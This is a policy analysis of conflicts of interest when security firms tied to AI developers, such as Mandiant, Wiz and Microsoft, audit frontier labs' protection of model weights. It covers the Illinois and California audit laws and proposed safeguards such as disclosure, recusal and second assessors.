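| Mandiant (Google) | Rival; cloud supplier (2025) | Shareholder, 13.4%; cloud supplier; rival | Owner, since September 2022 | Rival; cloud supplier (2025) | Rival; shareholder in parent company (2015) |
| Wiz (Google) | Rival; cloud supplier (2025) | Shareholder, 13.4%; cloud supplier; rival | Owner, since March 2026 | Rival; cloud supplier (2025) | Rival; shareholder in parent company (2015) |
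| Microsoft | Shareholder, 24% (September 2026); cloud supplier; rival | Shareholder, under 5%; cloud supplier; rival | Rival | Rival; cloud supplier (2022) | Rival; resells its models (2025) |

Every firm in the table has a tie to at least one AI developer. The rows for Mandiant and Wiz differ only in the date Google acquired them, so a lab that hired Wiz to check Mandiant's work would get a second opinion from a firm with the same owner.

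Google, which owns Mandiant, competes with OpenAI for users and business customers, so a public finding that OpenAI's defences were poor could help Google. OpenAI is also a Google Cloud customer, which gives Google some reason to keep it happy, but Google's own models probably matter more to it than one cloud contract. Google's interests in Anthropic's case are much more evenly balanced. A harsh verdict might push some Claude customers to Gemini, but it could also reduce the value of Google's $147 billion stake in Anthropic and worry Anthropic, which has promised Google Cloud at least $121.3 billion. Nobody outside Google can say which interest would weigh more, and the answer might differ between the people who run Gemini and those who run Google Cloud.

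If Mandiant assessed Google, it would be judging its own parent company. Its consultants may well know Google's systems better than any outsider could, and Google can use them for internal testing, but other people would have little reason to treat the result as an outside assessment. Meta is in much the same position as OpenAI, since it competes with Google and rents some computing from it.

Google invested in SpaceX in 2015, long before SpaceX owned an AI lab. Unless it had sold its shares by the time SpaceX took over xAI in 2026, Google gained an interest in a lab it had never invested in directly. Someone checking Mandiant for conflicts in 2025 could have looked up xAI's investors and missed the link, because it came through a merger between two other companies.

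Microsoft's strongest tie is to OpenAI. It owns about 24% of the company, rents it computing capacity, takes a share of its sales and is owed $7.2 billion by it. The two also compete, but based on Microsoft's published figures, it has far more to lose than to gain from OpenAI's troubles. The obvious worry is that Microsoft would be too lenient in assessing OpenAI's security.

Microsoft's stake in Anthropic is much smaller, and its interests as Anthropic's shareholder, supplier and reseller compete with its interest in OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival. A security failure at Anthropic might send customers to OpenAI, and Microsoft would receive part of what they spent. A table of direct ties can't show this kind of interest, which runs through a third company. Google has the same kind of interest when Mandiant looks at OpenAI, because Google owns a large part of Anthropic.

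Google is the only lab in the table that Microsoft competes with but neither owns part of nor supplies with computing. Someone reading Microsoft's assessment of Google would therefore have to allow only for excessive harshness.

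## The case for barring firms with a financial interest

The simplest way to deal with these conflicts is to bar any company that owns part of a lab, or competes with it, from giving the security assessment that outsiders rely on. The company could still sell the lab advice, software and emergency help. Illinois legislators have written a version of this rule into law, but it covers much less than the argument for the rule would justify.

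### Why ownership matters when the findings are secret

An assessor with a financial interest can produce a biased report without lying or taking orders from head office, because most of the work consists of judgements on which honest experts differ. Suppose testers discover that a copy of the weights sat on a researcher's laptop for two days. One assessor might call that a lapse the lab has since fixed, and another might call it a sign that the lab doesn't know where its weights are. A consultant whose employer owns a tenth of the lab can settle every doubtful point in the lab's favour and believe every word of the report. A consultant whose employer sells a competing model can settle them against the lab just as sincerely.

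Readers can correct for some biases. They would probably believe Microsoft if it called OpenAI's defences weak, because that would damage its own investment, but they would be less sure if it called them strong. This matters because a lab often wants an outside assessment so that it can show good news to customers and governments, and praise from a shareholder isn't convincing. Praise from a rival would be very convincing, so the argument from bias is weaker against rivals than against shareholders. Google's bias would be the hardest to allow for in an assessment of Anthropic, because Google is both an investor and a competitor, and readers would not know in which direction to correct.

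The better argument against assessors owned by rivals is that they would probably have to judge a lab's defences from incomplete information. An assessor has to learn which machines hold the weights, who can reach them, and which alarms don't work. The lab can forbid note-taking and make the assessor read everything on its premises, but an experienced engineer will remember the outline of a system after a day of looking at it. Managers at the lab know this, and would probably show a competitor's subsidiary as little as the contract allowed.

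This argument has limits. Google already runs some of the machines that Anthropic rents, so it would learn less from a Mandiant consultant than a rival with no such contract would learn from its own. An assessor's file on a lab would also attract spies whoever owned the assessor. Intruders stole FireEye's testing tools in 2020, when no AI lab owned the company.

Secrecy makes both problems worse. Nobody can responsibly publish a list of a lab's broken alarms, so outsiders can't check a security assessment the way they can rerun a published experiment. They see the conclusion without most of the reasons for it, though they can still check who wrote it and who owns the firm that wrote it. Reputation gives them only limited reassurance. Financial auditors who miss a fraud may be exposed when the company collapses, but a theft of model weights may go unnoticed, so an assessor who was too lenient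 might never be found out.

Supporters of a bar therefore don't have to show that a firm with a financial interest has ever slanted a report. They can point out that outsiders wouldn't know if one had. This makes their position hard to refute, even with years of good conduct by Mandiant or Microsoft, and that is a reason for some caution about it.

### The Illinois clause

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Latham & Watkins, gives the date as July 7 and describes the Act as the first in the US to require outside audits of large AI developers. The requirement covers companies that have trained a model with more than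 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must hire a third party every year to check whether it complies with the Act's main section, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a lab to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" on ten subjects. One is how the lab protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The auditor checks whether the lab has such practices and follows them. The Act sets no minimum strength for these protections, so a lab that planned only to stop criminals could pass while remaining vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service. The audit is therefore much narrower than an assessment of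 defences against state hackers, but the rule on who may perform it is the closest US law comes to the bar on firms with a financial interest that supporters want.

Under that rule, a lab may not hire an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party". This excludes both a security company that owns part of the lab and a security start-up in which the lab has invested. The lab may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The auditor must also disclose its procedures for managing conflicts of interest and any conflicts among the people who did the work. If an individual consultant has a financial interest, the rule apparently requires only disclosure.

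The Act doesn't define "financial interest". *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a note on the bill by the law firm McDermott, takes the clause to rule out any financial interest between a lab and its auditor except payment for the audit. Read broadly, that could cover a large supply contract. The text gives this reading some support, because legislators thinking only of shares had little need to say that a lab may pay its auditor. But they may have said so only to introduce the ban on payment by result. In ordinary business language, an interest "in" a company usually means owning part of it or having a claim on its profits, and a court could well adopt that narrower meaning. Latham & Watkins and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* repeat the clause in much the same words and don't say how far it reaches.

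Legislators also set no minimum size for a disqualifying financial interest. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so an auditing firm with some of its cash in a stock-market fund might own a tiny part of Anthropic, which on a literal reading would disqualify it. The accounting profession treats any direct interest in a client as disqualifying, but an indirect interest only if it is material. A court might borrow that distinction, because auditors under the Act must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", the American accounting profession's name for its own rules.

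It is also unclear whose interests count. The drafters defined an "affiliate" as anyone who controls a company, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. They used the term in the rule for adding up a lab's revenue but not in the auditor clause, which mentions neither parents nor subsidiaries. A lawyer for a firm with ownership ties to a lab could argue that the omission was deliberate.

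Ownership disclosures to the state will be of little help in checking auditors for financial ties to labs. From January 2027, a privately held lab must tell the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security who owns 5% or more of it, while a publicly traded lab must name only holders of 50% or more. OpenAI would have to list Microsoft while OpenAI remains private. Anthropic, which went public in November, would not have to list Google or Amazon, so an official checking its auditor would need to look in Anthropic's securities filings.

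Only the state attorney general can sue over a breach. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue that brings a company under the audit duty. The Act does not give the agency power to define a financial interest, so the term's meaning may stay unclear until the attorney general takes a lab to court. Congress could also pass a law that labs may follow instead of the Act, if Illinois officials designate it as an adequate substitute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* points out that a substitute must include third-party audits at least as rigorous as those in Illinois.

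Supporters of a bar can also point out that the public will see little of an audit. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect its cybersecurity, which would probably include details of how it guards its weights. The state agency and the attorney general can ask for access, but the Act's wording allows redactions there too. Any unredacted copy or auditor's working papers they obtain are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. The lab must describe and justify each kind of redaction as far as secrecy permits, which helps a little, but readers might still see the auditor's conclusion without the reasons for it.

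### California's looser tests

On September 9, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing. One creates a public register of AI auditors, and the other lets the state designate expert bodies called independent verification organisations. Companies can already seek outside testing, CIO Dive notes, and neither law requires it. California's existing frontier AI law does not require audits either, so the new rules mostly concern how auditors must behave once hired.

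AB 1405 creates the register. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must refuse the job if it has a financial, business or employment tie, or any "other interest or relationship", that a reasonable person would expect to compromise its independence or objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself disqualify an auditor.

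This test covers more kinds of conflict than the one in Illinois. A supply contract is a business relationship, and having a parent that competes with the lab could count as an "other interest". But the conflict must also be serious enough to threaten the auditor's judgement, and the auditor is the first to decide whether it is. California's Government Operations Agency may investigate after a complaint, but it must give the auditor notice and a chance to fix the problem before removing the auditor from the register. An auditor that accepts work despite a prohibited conflict breaks the California law, whereas the Illinois law makes the lab responsible for not hiring a conflicted auditor.

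AB 1405 also bars auditors from evaluating a system or control that they materially designed, built or ran for the client. Illinois has no equivalent ban. For security firms, the ban could matter as much as shareholdings, because many of them sell the products they would be judging. A lab that uses Wiz to look for weaknesses in its cloud accounts, for example, probably could not hire Wiz to audit that work.

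The rules on individuals became weaker as the bill went through the legislature. Earlier versions would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law forbids them to seek or accept such a job only while they are working on the audit, so they could start negotiating the day after it ends. It also bars people from an audit if they worked on its subject for the client during the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own independence code instead of these rules.

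AB 1405 may not apply to the Illinois audits. It covers compliance with "state law", which in context probably means California law, and one clause exempts audits under other statutes that come into operation before its own effective dates. The Illinois audits begin a year before the California registration rule, though lawyers could argue about which date matters.

SB 813 is further from a bar. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), instructs the Government Operations Agency to write criteria for verification organisations by January 1, 2028. The agency must consider whether an applicant identifies and manages conflicts, including by ensuring that financial relationships do not affect its judgement. It must also consider whether the applicant is free of "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses and that company's affiliates. In this second criterion, legislators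 were concerned with labs that control their assessors. A stake in the lab held by the assessor's parent company is one of the financial relationships to be managed, so a firm such as Mandiant could presumably qualify if its policies satisfied the agency.

The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so labs will have some influence over who is considered fit to assess them. But designation carries less legal weight than it would have under an early draft, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That draft would have led courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it.

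### Four audits under the Illinois clause

How the Illinois clause applies to particular firms depends heavily on words it leaves undefined. The ownership figures are from autumn 2026, and the audits are hypothetical.

Google, which owns Mandiant, also owns 13.4% of Anthropic. If Google signed the contract for Mandiant to audit Anthropic, the clause would plainly forbid the audit. If Mandiant could sign as a separate company, its lawyers could argue that Mandiant itself owns no Anthropic shares and that legislators chose not to mention parent companies. The text does not rule out this argument, but I expect a court would be unsympathetic, since the Act calls for an "independent" audit and the argument would let any shareholder get round the clause by setting up a subsidiary.

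An audit of OpenAI by Mandiant is the more troubling case, because it could probably go ahead. Google is not a known shareholder in OpenAI, and neither its competing models nor its stake in Anthropic gives it a financial interest in OpenAI. If the clause covers only shares, it would allow the audit. If it also covers contracts, Google's sale of cloud computing to OpenAI would block the audit. That would be an odd way to reach the right result, since the contract gives Google a reason to be lenient with OpenAI. The clause does not cover the rivalry between the two companies, which gives Google a reason to be harsh.

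A rule barring firms with a financial interest would stop Microsoft from auditing OpenAI, however the rule was read. Microsoft owns about 24% of OpenAI, and its security teams are departments of Microsoft itself. The case would be harder if Microsoft sold every share, but its revenue-sharing agreement would continue, and a right to a share of another company's sales looks much like a financial interest. An ordinary contract to supply computing is less clear. If Microsoft had only its $250 billion Azure agreement, a narrow reading of the rule would allow it to audit OpenAI, though few people would call an auditor independent if its client had promised to buy $250 billion of its services.

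No AI lab owns the security firm CrowdStrike, so it would pass the narrow test, assuming that it and OpenAI hold no shares in each other. If the clause also covers contracts, CrowdStrike could lose the job because OpenAI bought its software or it bought OpenAI's models. Security firms and labs often do business with each other, so the broad reading might exclude many firms whose ties are slight.

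The table shows whether each audit could go ahead under different readings. The last column applies the test in AB 1405, supposing the law covered the audit.

| Audit | Illinois: only the auditor's own shares count | Illinois: the parent's shares count too | Illinois: contracts count as well | California: AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant of Anthropic | Yes, if Mandiant can sign for itself | No | No | Almost certainly not |
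| Mandiant of OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No | Doubtful |
| Microsoft of OpenAI | No | No | No | Almost certainly not |
| CrowdStrike of OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Only if they have no other contract | Depends on the contracts; no, if it would check its own product |

Only the Microsoft row has the same answer throughout. The Illinois clause works well for direct shareholders, whose conflict is also the easiest for outsiders to spot. It may not cover a shareholder's subsidiary or a very large supplier, and it does not cover a rival with no other tie.

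Legislators could fix much of this using terms already in the Act. Adding "or any affiliate of either" to the auditor clause would close the gap for subsidiaries. A further sentence excluding frontier developers and their affiliates would cover rivals. It would bar Mandiant and Wiz from auditing any lab, and Microsoft too if its own models used enough computing to meet the definition of a frontier developer. Large suppliers are harder to exclude, because any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary. The Act could exclude an auditor that, together with its affiliates, earns more than a set share of its revenue from the lab, but a company the size of Google could hold an enormous contract and still fall below that share. A dollar limit would work better for companies of that size.

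### Would a bar shut out the people who know most?

The main objection to a bar is that it would exclude auditors with scarce skills. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois Act's existing competence and independence requirements to significantly shrink the pool of qualified auditors in the short term. Ordinary financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety specialists may lack auditing experience or sufficient independence. A stricter clause of the kind just described would shrink the pool further and exclude some of the firms that have spent longest investigating state hackers.

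Supporters of a bar can answer that it would exclude these firms only from auditing. A lab could still buy Mandiant's intelligence, hire its testers and call its responders after a break-in. The Illinois auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, which would include any relevant reports by Mandiant's staff, so another firm could draw on Mandiant's findings when it audits the lab. This works if that firm knows enough to notice when a tester has gone easy on the lab, because an auditor who simply accepted Mandiant's report would also accept any bias in it.

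Supporters of a bar can also argue that it will lead more untied firms to offer these audits. Latham & Watkins suggests that firms with experience in related work, such as cybersecurity audits, might learn enough about frontier models to do this work before 2028. Experienced investigators can change employers, and a legal duty on developers to buy an audit every year gives untied firms a reason to recruit them. But few companies train frontier models and earn more than $500 million a year, so auditors would have few customers. Investigators who left Mandiant would also lose access to its records of past intrusions and its network of analysts, and the SolarWinds case suggests that such records help investigators recognise a state attacker early.

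How much the objection matters depends on what the assessor has to do. The Illinois audit checks whether a lab keeps its published promises, and the expertise the Act requires is in the safety of frontier models. A competent auditor could do much of that without any experience of foreign intelligence services, so little would be lost by excluding Mandiant. The loss could be serious when the task is to judge whether a lab could keep such a service out. But excluding the firm would also have a benefit there, because outsiders are least able to check that assessment. A lab that wants to find its own weaknesses has good reason to hire the most experienced people available, whoever owns their firm, while a government that needs to rely on the answer has more reason to accept a less experienced assessor who has nothing to gain from it.

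## The case for using tied firms under safeguards

A government that has to rely on an assessment might get both experience and independence by letting a tied firm such as Mandiant take part under conditions that limit its owner's influence. Whether this is better than excluding the firm depends on how much its experience adds and whether the conditions work.

### Why a lab might want a tied firm

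An assessor who has never investigated a state-backed intrusion has to guess what one would look like. Penetration testers try to imitate these attackers, but Brundage and colleagues point out that stronger attackers are harder and more expensive to imitate, and that a real one might succeed where a realistic simulation fails. People who have worked on dozens of real cases know how such intruders behave once they are inside. Few firms have handled that many, partly because victims tend to call firms already known for this work, which gives those firms still more experience.

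An independent assessor without this knowledge may be of little use. Brundage and colleagues draw that lesson from aviation, where overseers who lack their own technical expertise risk becoming "rubber stamps" for the companies they oversee. Mandiant's experience would not cover everything at a lab, though. Conventional security audits are well established, according to the same paper, but methods for assessing how a lab protects its weights are far less developed. Mandiant's consultants would probably be most useful in assessing the laptops, logins and suppliers around the weights, since they have seen spies exploit such things. They would have less of an advantage in judging what an AI agent inside the lab could reach.

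A firm with thousands of clients also has a reputation to protect. If it were caught softening one report, it could lose far more from its other clients than it gained from this one. That reasoning works fairly well for an independent firm, which gains only a fee and perhaps the next contract from a soft report, but less well for a subsidiary, whose parent may gain much more. Suppose a softened report had a one in ten chance of being discovered, and the scandal would wipe out the whole $5.4 billion that Google paid for Mandiant. Google's expected loss would be $540 million, or less than 0.4% of its $147 billion stake in Anthropic. If an honest report would reduce the value of that stake by more than $540 million, Google could expect to gain from the soft one.

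This calculation is crude. A scandal would also hurt Google's cloud business, which is worth much more than Mandiant, and Mandiant's consultants have their own careers to protect. Google's managers might never consider interfering. But Mandiant's reputation restrains Google much less than it would restrain Mandiant's founders if they still owned the firm.

Reputation can fail to restrain independent firms too. According to Brundage and colleagues, the energy company Enron paid its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9 billion, so it had no sensible reason to risk the whole firm for a client that brought in well under 1% of that. It still collapsed in 2002. Brundage and colleagues partly blame internal incentives that favoured keeping clients happy, and the partners who looked after Enron had more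 to lose than the firm did if Enron was unhappy.

A security assessor's mistakes are also less likely to become public than Andersen's were, and contracts can make that worse. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with organisations that test its models before release. Under these terms, the assessor must keep its work and the terms of the agreement confidential, and must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it checks publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several assessors have published after such a check. The agreements cover tests of models, but a contract to examine the company's network is unlikely to be less strict. Under such terms, an assessor's reputation depends largely on what the lab allows it to publish.

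A rival's subsidiary has a different advantage, since it has good reason to look hard for faults. The testers' motive matters little when they can demonstrate what they found. If Mandiant's testers copied a harmless dummy file out of the system where OpenAI keeps its weights, OpenAI's engineers could repeat the steps to confirm it. But a rival may exaggerate when judging whether a flaw is critical or minor. The testers may also hold back if they find a weakness that Google shares, because a harsh report on OpenAI could lead to awkward questions about Google.

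Finally, a cloud partner already guards part of the lab's systems. Microsoft has run machines for OpenAI for years and knows how they are set up, which a newcomer might take months to learn. It may also hold records from the lowest layers of software that the lab itself can't see. But an assessment by Microsoft would cover some of Microsoft's own work. Andersen had a similar problem at Enron, where it audited work it had helped design as a consultant. A cloud partner could still be very useful by handing over its records and answering questions while someone else reached the conclusions.

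### What Brundage and colleagues say about independence

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, contains detailed rules for keeping auditors independent. It calls for independent third parties to do the audits, and it doesn't count a company's internal audit team as one, even if that team has some freedom from the people who build the products. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess labs, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in rules that their employers could meet.

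Under Brundage and colleagues' rules, a lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the company and should disclose any indirect conflicts. Other people on the audit may hold equity if they disclose it. This rule is looser because many experts on frontier AI own shares in the labs, and the group worries that excluding all of these experts could leave too few qualified auditors. In January 2026 they estimated that specialist non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI evaluation. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research about 15 to 20.

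They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between labs and auditors, public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, and a strict separation between auditing and consulting. Auditors may depart from these rules where the shortage makes it necessary, but should justify and prominently disclose any departure.

The paper's rule for firms is that an audit firm should not depend on any one client for a material part of its income, meaning enough that an observer could reasonably doubt its independence. In other fields the benchmark is typically 10% or 15% of annual fees. Brundage and colleagues don't choose a figure for AI, but they suggest that the threshold may have to be higher, because there are so few frontier developers that a specialist auditor might find it difficult to stay below 15%.

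A large security firm would easily pass this test because it has so many other customers, but its owner might not. OpenAI accounts for about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, and Anthropic would account for roughly 14% of Google Cloud's sales. Both shares fall between the two benchmarks. The comparison is loose, because regulators designed the benchmarks for audit fees and these payments are mostly for computing. Still, the payments are large enough to raise the doubt that the benchmarks are meant to catch, and a test of Mandiant's own fees alone would miss them.

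Brundage and colleagues do not settle how to treat indirect holdings, such as an auditor's units in a stock-market fund that includes a lab, or shares in another company that owns part of the lab. They suggest adapting existing guidance on auditors' investments and say that such cases need more work. At a tied firm, such holdings are the usual case. Google pays many of its employees partly in shares, so a Mandiant consultant assessing Anthropic could easily own a small part of Anthropic through Google. If the same consultant assessed Google, the holding would be direct, and they could not lead the audit.

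Brundage and colleagues also set stricter rules for audits that are meant to give more confidence. At the lowest of their four levels of assurance, ordinary conflict-of-interest disclosures are enough. The second adds cooling-off periods, limits on dependence on one client, and published terms of engagement. At the third, someone other than the lab has to pay. A tied firm that disclosed its ties might therefore be acceptable for a limited check lasting a few weeks, but a government would want much more assurance before relying on a lab to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

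*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), on evaluators who work inside labs, similarly argues that the pool of experts is so small that excluding everyone with past connections to a frontier developer would probably be impractical and undesirable, and that it would be better to disclose conflicts and manage them in proportion to their seriousness. This is persuasive for people who have left a lab, because they can wait a year and sell their shares, although Brundage and colleagues note that selling at short notice is difficult when the lab is still private. Mandiant can't remove its conflict in these ways because Google owns it. The scarcity argument also applies mostly to experts on AI models, since Brundage and colleagues describe a better-established supply of penetration testers and other security assessors. A shortage of people who have fought state hackers would support the case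 for tied firms more than a shortage of model evaluators would.

### Disclosing the ties

Disclosure is the cheapest safeguard. The assessor states its interests in the report and readers make allowance for them.

The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, RAND and six other organisations founded in December 2025, has a standard for outside evaluations called AEF-1. It covers independence, access and transparency, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Brundage, who helped write the standard, and his colleagues report that it requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer, and forbids payment that depends on the results.

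SecureBio, an organisation that tests whether models could help people make biological weapons, co-developed AEF-1 and has published an account of how it follows the standard. In every public report, it states whether it received funding for the work and discloses other relevant conflicts of interest. Some developers cover its costs, and in other cases it takes no money. It does not let any AI developer exercise "organizational or financial control" over its assessments. SecureBio can promise this because it is independent, but Mandiant could not meet that condition even if it disclosed everything about its relationship with Google, because Google owns it.

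*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites the Forum for a further minimum condition, that evaluators should avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess. If Google's ties counted as Mandiant's, Google's contract with Anthropic would surely be a significant tie. So a tied firm could not satisfy the evaluators' own rules just by disclosing its ties. But the Forum's members designed AEF-1 for evaluations of developers' AI systems, and it fits some other cases imperfectly, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). A lab commissioning a test of its network could reasonably say that the standard wasn't written for that job.

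Disclosure was weak before AEF-1. *Audit Cards* (2025), a review of existing evaluation reports, found that most omitted crucial context such as the auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest. METR now promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), says evaluators should, at a minimum, report any potential conflict.

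A tied firm's disclosure would have to be detailed to be useful to readers. If Mandiant assessed a lab, for example, stating that it is part of Google Cloud would not be enough. Readers would also need to know the size of Google's stake in the lab, the value of the contracts between Google and the lab, the products on which they compete, and the names of any Google managers who saw the draft. The disclosure would need a date, because such figures can change within weeks.

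SecureBio's redaction policy would also suit security reports. Developers may ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't use redactions to hide unfavourable results, and SecureBio states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. With a similar statement, readers of a lab's security assessment could at least learn whether the redacted material would change their judgement.

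### Separating staff from the parent company

A firm can also try to keep its owner out of the work. In company takeovers, buyers use "clean teams", whose members see the other side's confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for audits, along with monitored devices, work on the lab's premises, and splitting an audit so no single auditor sees everything. A Mandiant clean team could examine OpenAI without sending its notes to anyone at Google, and its members could agree not to work on Google's AI security for a year or two afterwards.

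Keeping a lab's information from Google would be awkward if Mandiant did the assessment. Much of Mandiant's value comes from the Google analysts who study state hackers, so its consultants would need to consult them during the work. If a consultant at OpenAI asks whether anyone has seen a certain group attack a certain make of login server, the analysts can guess what OpenAI uses and perhaps what has gone wrong there. Consultants could instead search a copy of the analysts' records on the lab's premises, but then they couldn't talk to the people who wrote them.

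A clean team protects the lab's secrets better than it protects the independence of the verdict, because its members still know who owns the firm and who will decide on their next promotion. The closest precedent is in aviation, where the US regulator let Boeing employees act as its representatives in certifying Boeing's own aircraft. Boeing eventually certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died when two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. Brundage and colleagues report that in internal surveys, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. Boeing's employees were judging their own company's product, so the pressure on a Mandiant team assessing another lab would probably be weaker. But Boeing's employees had a formal duty to represent the regulator's interests, and that evidently did not free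 them from their employer's influence.

Separation would work better if Google gave up some control over the assessment team. For example, it could let an outside panel decide the team's pay and promotion during the assessment, and let the lab or a regulator inspect records of contact between the team and the rest of Google. Ownership would still matter, but a manager who wanted a softer report would have fewer ways to press for one.

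### Recusal

According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), financial conflicts can be managed through disclosure and recusal, while political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain. Recusal means stepping aside from a case or decision because of a conflict. Some members of the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that drew partly on industry, did this in cases involving their employers' interests. The paper also calls for research on how conflicts of interest affect AI evaluators' judgement, so its claim about financial conflicts probably rests on experience in other fields.

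Recusal works when the conflict belongs to one person, such as a consultant who used to work at OpenAI, and colleagues can take over the assessment. It works badly when the whole firm has the conflict. Mandiant's parent, Google, owns, holds shares in or competes with every frontier lab, so a strict recusal rule would bar Mandiant from assessing any of them.

A firm could instead recuse itself from part of the job. Mandiant's staff, for example, might search a lab's records for signs of an intruder and describe what they found, but leave others to decide how serious the findings were and what to tell the government. That would remove much of the room for bias, because ratings are easier to slant than descriptions, but the searchers could still slant the result by choosing where to look.

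### Working under an unconnected lead

Someone else would then have to run the assessment. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor take responsibility for the scope, conclusions and report, and bring in specialists for particular tasks. They suggest the specialist role for people who have recently left a lab, when a long cooling-off period would exclude too many of them. That role could also suit a tied firm. For instance, the lead auditor could ask Mandiant whether the lab's logs would reveal an intruder who stayed quiet for six months. Mandiant would answer only that question and hand over its working notes.

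The lead auditor might just put its name on a report that the specialist wrote. Brundage and colleagues accept this risk but point out that it exists even without conflict-of-interest rules. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. A lead that has to sign has a reason to ask questions, but it may still lack the knowledge to ask good ones. A firm that has never handled a state-backed intrusion might accept a weak answer about the logs in good faith.

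A lab might hire its penetration testers separately, before the lead auditor arrives, and show the auditor only a summary. Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to have access to the findings of such tests and to make sure that there is no gap between the work on ordinary security and the work on risks specific to AI. The lead auditor should probably also choose which specialist to use, because the lab could otherwise pick a subsidiary of its own shareholder for the question that worried it most.

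### A second assessor on the same evidence

The best protection against a lenient assessment is to have another firm assess the same thing. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could check audits by having a separate auditor repeat one with equivalent access. They also propose measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. When assessing a lab, Mandiant and a second firm could receive the same logs, network diagrams and test results, and each write its conclusions before seeing the other's. Both could record beforehand what they would count as a serious failure, so that neither could change its standard after seeing the results.

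Disagreement between the two firms would show the lead which judgements need explaining, though it would not prove bias, since the second firm might be less skilled. Over many assessments, the lead might also see that the tied firm was always gentler on the lab its parent owned, which a single report could not show.

The second firm can also have ties, provided its owner's interests oppose those of the first firm's owner. Microsoft, for example, has invested in OpenAI, while Google competes with it. If both firms found the same weakness, OpenAI could hardly blame Google's rivalry. Courts use opposing experts in much the same way. The two firms could still share a bias, though, because Microsoft and Google both build frontier models and might both prefer the public not to hear that models are easy to steal.

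Cost shouldn't be much of an obstacle. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at their lowest level and $1 million or more at the next, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. Secrecy is a stronger objection, since each additional assessor is another organisation that knows the lab's weaknesses. The lab could reduce that risk by keeping the evidence on its premises and having both teams work there.

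When two firms assess a lab from the same evidence, gaps in that evidence affect both. Neither will find an intruder whose actions the lab didn't record, and if the first firm chose which machines to examine, the second will see evidence only from those machines. The second firm therefore needs the right to request more evidence.

Under this safeguard, the second assessor also needs roughly as much experience of state hackers as the first, or its disagreement will carry little weight. People with that experience are hard to find, and a lab that could hire two such firms without ties would have little reason to bring in Mandiant.

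## Do an owner's interests show in what these firms publish

The value of safeguards such as a second assessor depends on whether an owner's interests affect a security firm's judgement. Full assessments of labs stay private, but Google, Microsoft and their security businesses have published findings about rivals, partners and themselves. In 2024 a US government board also judged Microsoft after hearing from several of its competitors.

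A report that embarrasses a rival is weak evidence of bias, because an unbiased firm might have published it too. A report that hurts the firm itself or its partner can be more informative. The most informative cases are the rare ones where readers can compare what a company knew with what it told the public.

### Reports on rivals

In January 2025 researchers at Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had left a database open to anyone on the internet. Fortune (2025) reported that they found it "within minutes" of starting to look and that it required no password. According to Wiz, an outsider could have taken full control of the database, which held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly secured the database.

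DeepSeek's American competitors stood to gain from Wiz's report of an exposed DeepSeek database, and so did Wiz, which sells software that finds such databases. But no AI developer owned Wiz yet, since Google agreed to buy it two months later. Wiz researcher Gal Nagli wrote that the rapid adoption of DeepSeek's models had led the team to examine the company, according to TechTarget's *Wiz reveals DeepSeek database exposed API keys, chat history*. DeepSeek had released its R1 model nine days before Wiz published. Security firms get more attention for finding holes in famous companies, so an independent firm may pick the same targets as a firm owned by a rival.

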